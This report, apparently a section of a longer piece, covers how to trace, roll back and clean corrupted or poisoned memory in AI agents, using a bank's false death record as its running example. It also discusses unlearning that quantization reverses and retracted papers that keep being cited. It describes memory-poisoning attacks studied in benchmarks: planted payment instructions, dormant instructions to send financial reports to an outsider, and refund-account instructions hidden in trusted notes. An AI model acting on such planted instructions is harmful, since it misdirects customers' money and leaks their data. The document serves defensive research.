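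The desk received 29 reports in its first month. Panteia's *Evaluatie Meldpunt Fouten in Overheidsregistraties*, an evaluation for the interior ministry (BZK), counts 504 reports in 2021 and 1,115 in 2023, most of them from citizens. The ministry's table gives the same figure for 2023 and lists 7,115 reports to a separate desk for identity fraud and identity errors.

The increase may mean that more people have heard of the desk, not that the registers have got worse. The desk is for people who couldn't settle the matter with the organisation concerned, so the figures don't count all errors, or show how many people got their money back or had a decision reversed. Panteia describes the desk's role as support, which is less than the power to compel that the auditors had asked for.

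### Few AI agents can roll back

Research on AI agents has paid much less attention to repair than to storing and finding memories. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, sorted 435 works by what they do with an agent's stored information. Of these, 269 include retrieval and 200 include writing, but only 27 include any way to roll back a bad record's effects.

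The exact number of works that cover rollback is uncertain. A second person classified 236 of the works, and the two reviewers agreed on only 11 of the 19 that either had marked as covering rollback. The 435 works also include benchmarks, surveys and older work on human memory, so the figure doesn't measure the share of agent products that lack rollback. But even if the true number were three times as high, rollback would be far rarer than retrieval.

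The count combines three abilities. Some systems can restore a stored fact, others can reverse the steps of an unfinished task, and a few try to deal with effects outside the system, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last ability the rarest and the most important. They found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required.

Two methods published since then trace the effects of a bad memory. *MemTX* (2026) revokes conclusions that rest on the bad record and quarantines summaries and shared copies until the system can rebuild them from the remaining sources. For actions such as refunds, it logs that a compensating action is needed if the original can be reversed, and otherwise records that an irreversible effect has left the system. Each tool has a fixed label as reversible or irreversible, so the method doesn't detect when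 a refund that could still be cancelled becomes final.

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a method that starts with a failed task and a memory already diagnosed as faulty. The method traces the steps that may have depended on the memory, but keeps those with independent support from a trusted source, such as a card freeze that a confirmed theft also justifies. It then reruns the affected steps that matter for the answer. Like the database method, it can't undo irreversible actions in the outside world.

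### What an agent would have to log

To use the database method, a developer could treat each of an agent's tasks as a transaction. The system would then have to log the following:

| What to log | Why the repair needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact version of every entry the agent retrieved | A later rewrite may have changed the entry, so its name alone doesn't show what the agent read. |
| Every entry it wrote, merged or deleted, with the earlier text | The system needs something to restore. |
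| The order of all reads and writes | A task that read an entry before the error, like T3, can stand. |
| An identifier for each message to or from another agent | The correction has to reach whoever received the mistake. |
| Every outside action, with its receipt and a way to make up for it | Staff need a list of payments, refusals and letters to review. |

The agent's software can record all of this without determining which entries are true. The log is also practical to store. If an agent reads and writes 100 kilobytes of text per task and completes 10,000 tasks a day, its log grows by about a gigabyte a day, less than Askbot's did.

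Deciding what counts as a read is harder. As with tracing provenance, counting every retrieved note marks many unaffected tasks as affected, while counting only the notes that seem to have influenced a task may miss some of the damage.

Rerunning a task is less reliable with a language model than with an ordinary program, because the model may word its answer differently even if the correction didn't affect the task. If the system treats every new wording as a change, it will send repairs to other agents, whose answers may then change as well. A developer can limit this by reusing the logged output of every step that didn't depend on the bad record, and by checking whether a new answer differs in substance before passing it on.

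A rerun can also repeat an action. Suppose the agent at Bakker's bank refunds a €30 fee, and the bank then restores the agent's memory from before the refund. The restored memory shows the refund as unpaid, so the agent requests it again in slightly different words. The payment service treats this as a new request and pays another €30. Ding and colleagues describe research that found restoring an agent can even bring back permissions it has already used up. The remedy is to keep the log of irreversible actions outside the state that gets restored, and to give the agent the original receipt when it tries to repeat an action.

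Finally, the bank has to decide how long to keep the log. If it deletes old versions after 90 days and the mistake in Bakker's file comes to light after 120, it can still correct the file, but it can no longer trace which tasks read the false date in the first month. If it keeps everything for years, it also keeps the false record of her death and the accusation of fraud, and has to make sure no agent retrieves them as current facts.

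## How completely can a corrupted store be cleaned?

Suppose the bank has traced Ruth Bakker's false date of death through its own files and corrected or deleted everything it found. To know whether the clean-up worked, it has to check that the bad content is gone, that the good content is still there, and that the bad content doesn't come back.

Doing nothing passes the second test perfectly, because every good record stays. Wiping the store passes the first, but the bank would lose every customer's history, including the note that Bakker showed her passport. A clean-up therefore has to do reasonably well on all three tests.

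The first test is harder than it looks. A record that the bank has marked invalid but left in the store counts as gone only if the software enforces the mark, and a search for the original wording will miss a reworded copy. The third test takes time. The FTC waited a year before it measured the 1 per cent return rate in credit files, but researchers studying AI agents rarely wait. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey by Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), found little evidence on what happens after a repaired agent goes back to work and starts storing new records.

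### A score for clean-ups

One benchmark combines the three tests into a single number. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common format for the memory operations of different AI agents, and also tests how well its delete operations can rescue a corrupted store. The test plants 30 bad entries, runs a clean-up procedure and calculates

$$\text{score} = \frac{2EU}{E+U}\times R,$$

where $E$ is the share of bad entries removed, $U$ is a measure of how much useful content remains, and $R$ measures resistance to return. The fraction is the harmonic mean of $E$ and $U$, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. It is zero if either is zero, so doing nothing and wiping the store both score zero.

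Suppose a store at Bakker's bank holds 100 good notes and 20 bad ones. All the numbers in the table are invented, and $R$ is the share of removed notes that do not reappear within a month.

| Clean-up | Bad notes removed | Good notes kept | Removed notes that stay away | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 0 of 20 | 100 of 100 | – | 0 |
| Wipe the store | 20 of 20 | 0 of 100 | 20 of 20 | 0 |
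| Delete every note from outside the bank | 16 of 20 | 60 of 100 | 12 of 16 | 0.51 |
| Delete only the notes that staff have identified | 10 of 20 | 100 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 0.60 |

For the third row, the harmonic mean of 0.8 and 0.6 is about 0.69, and multiplying by 0.75 gives 0.51. Deleting only the identified notes scores higher, but it leaves 11 bad notes after a month, compared with 8 after the broader deletion. If a single bad note could cause a payment to go to a stranger, the bank might sensibly choose the broader deletion despite its lower score.

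Munirathinam compared seven procedures. The best one deleted every entry from an untrusted source and scored 0.64. It removed the bad entries in four of the five classes, which Munirathinam calls direct, laundered, dormant and procedural.

No automatic procedure removed the fifth class, "entangled" entries, without also destroying good content. An entangled entry is an instruction inside an otherwise true memory from a trusted source. For example, a note might record that a customer prefers letters to email and that refunds should go to a certain account. Deleting the note loses the preference, but keeping it leaves the instruction in place. The paper's recovery tool sets such entries aside for review by a person, who could rewrite the note.

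Scanning the text for suspicious content hardly worked. A set of detectors from OWASP, a software security organisation, scored 0.036. These detectors look for signs of injected commands and leaked secrets, and a plausible false statement contains neither.

Entangled entries don't explain the whole gap between 0.64 and a perfect score. If the five classes were equally large, the best procedure removed 80 per cent of the bad entries and would have scored 0.89 without other failures. It must also have lost some useful content or let some bad content return, but the combined score doesn't show which.

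The test is small, and the same person designed the format, the recovery tool and the benchmark. Deleting by source also suits planted entries, which often come from outside. Deleting by source would not have helped Bakker, because the bank trusts the register that supplied the false date. The winning procedure might well have kept the date and deleted the record of her phone call.

### When the agent has to find the problem

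In *MEMSECBENCH*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in which the agent had to clean its own memory. They wrote 310 cases and ran each one on 24 combinations of two agent programs, four memory systems and three language models.

In one of their examples, an attacker places a payment instruction that is valid until 30 June in a supplier's document. The agent saves it as a supplier preference and drops the date, so the temporary instruction becomes a permanent rule. In July the agent pays an invoice into an obsolete account. A good repair removes that rule and keeps the supplier's other preferences.

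The researchers first checked that the planted content had reached the memory, which happened in 84.2 per cent of cases on average. They then gave the agent a general instruction to repair its memory. The wording was the same in every case and didn't mention the planted content. Afterwards, a language model compared the store before and after the repair. (Its verdicts across the whole benchmark matched those of two human annotators about 91 per cent of the time.)

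| Result of the repair | Share of successfully poisoned cases (%) |
|---|---:|
| Planted content gone, all required harmless memories kept | 56.1 |
| Planted content gone, something harmless lost | 30.2 |
| Planted content still there, all required harmless memories kept | 6.4 |
| Failed both checks | 7.3 |

Agents removed the planted content in 86.3 per cent of these cases, but kept all the harmless memories in only 62.5 per cent. The first figure alone would make the repairs look much better than they were.

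The second check is strict, since losing one required memory fails the whole case. If a case had ten harmless memories and the agent kept each with a probability of 95 per cent, it would keep all ten only about 60 per cent of the time. So the result doesn't mean that agents erased more than a third of the good content. Still, losing even one memory could matter if it recorded a customer's allergy or change of address.

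Results also vary widely around the averages. With GPT-5.5 and the memory system A-MEM, 93 per cent of repairs passed both checks when the agent ran in the OpenClaw program, but only 24 per cent did when it ran in Hermes. The model and memory system were the same, so much of the difference probably comes from how each program lets the agent read and edit its memory. A company therefore can't predict its own results from the average or from which memory product it uses.

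Chen and colleagues compared the store just before and just after the repair, so their 56.1 per cent covers only two of the three tests. Some of the content that was gone after the repair could have come back later.

### When somebody already knows which entry is bad

Results look better when the researchers already know which entries are bad. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models on 1,227 cases. Without a defence, the planted entries changed the agent's answer to the one the attacker wanted in about 63 per cent of cases. The researchers then removed the known bad entries from the text the agent had retrieved and asked the same question again.

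| What the attacker planted | Example | Wrong answers that became right after removal (%) |
|---|---|---:|
| One harmful entry | A false web address for the company's software | 95.7 |
| Several entries that do harm only together | Notes that there are two systems, that the new one is faster, and that it is at a certain address | 88.9 |
| An entry that does nothing until a certain task comes up | An instruction to send a copy of the monthly financial report to an outsider | 92.2 |

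Agents therefore rarely kept following a bad entry once they stopped receiving it, which is consistent with how well a filter at the store worked against revoked policies.

The result is weaker evidence about cleaning a store, because Gao and colleagues removed the entries from the retrieved text and left the store unchanged. They also knew exactly which entries to remove, including every fragment of those that were harmful only in combination. A bank employee without that knowledge would have no reason to delete the note about the faster system, even after reading it. Each case also tested the planted content on a later task, without months of ordinary work in which the agent could have written new records based on it.

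This also explains why these results look much better than those from *MEMSECBENCH*, where the agent had to find the problem and edit the memory without damaging the rest of it. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because one study examined the agent's answers and the other the contents of the store.

A more thorough repair can work if somebody supplies the list of bad entries and the system has tracked what came from them. Uyar tested a method that deletes the stored entries derived from the known bad ones, then reruns the affected steps that wrote to memory. It was the only one of five methods that completely stopped the explicit attacks while keeping some of the good content. The test covered only eight chains of tasks, and the method resorts to a broad rollback when it can't safely rerun the steps.

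### What a deleted entry leaves behind

Deleting the original entry is easier than removing everything derived from it. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a deleted entry's content an agent can still produce. They gave an agent an invented secret code, let the memory system write a summary of the conversation, deleted the original message and asked for the code. An agent using the small model Qwen2.5-7B revealed it after one question about two-thirds of the time. An otherwise identical agent that had never received the code never produced it, so the first agent wasn't guessing.

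The summary in this test copied the messages word for word, so it always contained the code. The result shows that a deletion can miss a copy and that the model will readily use the copy that remains. The test didn't measure how often an ordinary summary would keep such a detail.

In a second experiment, no complete copy of the code survived in the store, so a search for the full code would have found nothing. The store kept the code's three parts in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them. Three models rebuilt the exact code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

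The agent stopped recovering the code when the researchers deleted every summary that drew on the original message, or rebuilt those summaries from the remaining messages. This worked because their system had recorded all the sources of each summary. Blocking the agent from saving the code again didn't have the same effect, because the existing copies remained.

Saleh and colleagues also found that a test can wrongly indicate success. In some runs the agent's reply contained the secret, but the scoring program missed it because it read a different part of the reply. Anyone testing a clean-up should therefore read a sample of the agent's replies.

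Learned skills are harder to trace than summaries. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires*, Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write skills, which were short pieces of advice, after each round of computing tasks and read them in the next. Performance improved until the third round and then fell. Removing the skills that caused the decline recovered only 17 per cent of the loss. The agent had written later skills while reading the faulty ones, and the later skills kept the bad advice with no record of its source.

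Shang and colleagues call this damage "structurally irreversible", which is an overstatement if the system has recorded which skills the agent was reading when it wrote each new one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all the descendants as well recovered more of the loss in this study, though not all of it. Existing skill libraries don't keep such a record, so their owners could not do the same.

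The two surveys list many places where content can survive a deletion. Combined, they give the bank something like this to check:

| Place | What can survive there |
|---|---|
| Conversation logs | The original statement, which the agent may summarise again |
| Summaries and lessons | A reworded or more general version |
| Search indexes | An entry for the deleted text, or a numerical version of it |
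| Caches and saved plans | Results from before the deletion, which the agent can reuse without searching its memory |
| Skills and workflow rules | A procedure based on the bad record that doesn't mention it |
| Permissions | Access that somebody gained or lost because of the record |
| Other agents' stores and shared files | Copies that the first agent can't reach |
| Snapshots of the store | The bad record itself, which returns if somebody restores the snapshot |
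| Audit records | An accurate account of the mistake, which is harmful if an agent retrieves it as a current fact |

Caches can be especially hard to inspect. Some systems save time by storing the intermediate calculations a model made while reading a text. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which reusing these calculations led to different decisions than rereading the same visible text. The stored calculations carried information from the earlier context, so checking only the text would have missed that information.

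In their survey of self-evolving agents, Chen and colleagues recommend quarantining the bad entry and recording what came from it before deleting anything. If the bank deletes the impostor note first, it may lose the only link to the reports that relied on it. They also argue that a repair should come with a list of the descendants it covered and the places nobody could check. The bank could then claim to have cleaned its own files, but not the credit bureau's.

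### The cost of deleting every descendant

Even if a system has recorded every link, following them all can remove a lot of good content. Lin and colleagues describe LinEra, a memory system that cautiously counts everything the model could see when it wrote a summary as a source of that summary. Deleting a source makes the summary unreadable. In a test on ten long conversations, LinEra deleted 1 per cent of the messages.

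| How the system wrote its memories | Derived memories lost (%) | Question-answering score, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
| One summary of each whole session | 73.0 | 27.8 → 13.8 |
| Separate memories for every four messages | 3.8 | 31.8 → 30.7 |

Deleting even a few messages affects most whole-session summaries, because each summary depends on many messages. The test measured the scores before the system had written new summaries from the remaining messages, so some of the loss may be temporary. A company can repair its memories with much less damage if it writes them from small pieces of conversation, but it has to choose that approach before the store is corrupted.

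### Why trained-in content is harder still

These methods all assume that the bad content is in a store, where software can delete it. Suppose the bank trains a language model on its agents' notes, including the one about an impostor. Training can spread the accusation across many of the model's weights, which also encode information about other customers and about language in general.

The bank could train a new model without the note, but that is expensive. Researchers have developed *unlearning* methods, which adjust an existing model so that it no longer produces certain content. As with cleaning a store, it is hard to remove the bad content without losing what should be kept. Large changes to the weights damage the model's other abilities, but small ones may only hide the content.

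Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that hidden content can easily return when a model is quantized, meaning that its weights are rounded so that it needs less memory and runs on cheaper hardware. After unlearning with methods designed to protect their other abilities, the models kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. That figure rose to 83 per cent when the researchers rounded the weights to 4 bits.

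Quantization, which compresses a model by rounding its weights, can undo the small changes made by unlearning. In an invented example, unlearning lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.48, and quantization then rounds every weight to the nearest quarter, a coarser step than real quantization uses. Both numbers become 0.5, so the change to that weight is lost. A company could test its model, find that the unlearned content was gone, and then bring it back by compressing the model for release.

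Rounding doesn't undo every kind of unlearning, since a method that makes larger changes may survive it. But a company would have to test the version it releases and retest it after any further training.

### Retracted papers that scientists keep citing

Science has had the same problem for much longer. When a journal retracts a paper, it normally leaves the paper online with a notice that readers should no longer rely on it. Copies on researchers' computers don't have this notice, and neither do the articles that have already cited the paper.

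Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, compared passages citing 7,813 retracted papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, from before and after each retraction. Of the 13,252 passages published after a retraction, only 722 (5.4 per cent) acknowledged it. The way citing authors wrote about the papers also hardly changed.

Some of those authors had probably finished their articles before the retraction, and others may have mentioned it elsewhere in the text. A retracted paper can also contain some correct findings. But it's hard to explain a figure as low as 5.4 per cent unless many authors either didn't know about the retraction or didn't think it worth mentioning. Citations declined as the retracted papers got older, but perhaps as much because of age as because of the notices, since most papers attract fewer citations over time.

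AI tools that search the scientific literature can repeat the mistake for many more readers. In 2025, MIT Technology Review tested four such tools with questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Depending on the tool, the answers cited between 5 and 18 of the papers, and none mentioned a retraction. The test was small, and ordinary users would see these papers less often because their questions wouldn't be based on them.

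One of the tools, Consensus, had lacked good data on retractions in its search engine, even though the retraction notices were public all along. It later added better data. Consensus cited 18 of the papers in the first test and 5 when the journalists repeated the test two months later.
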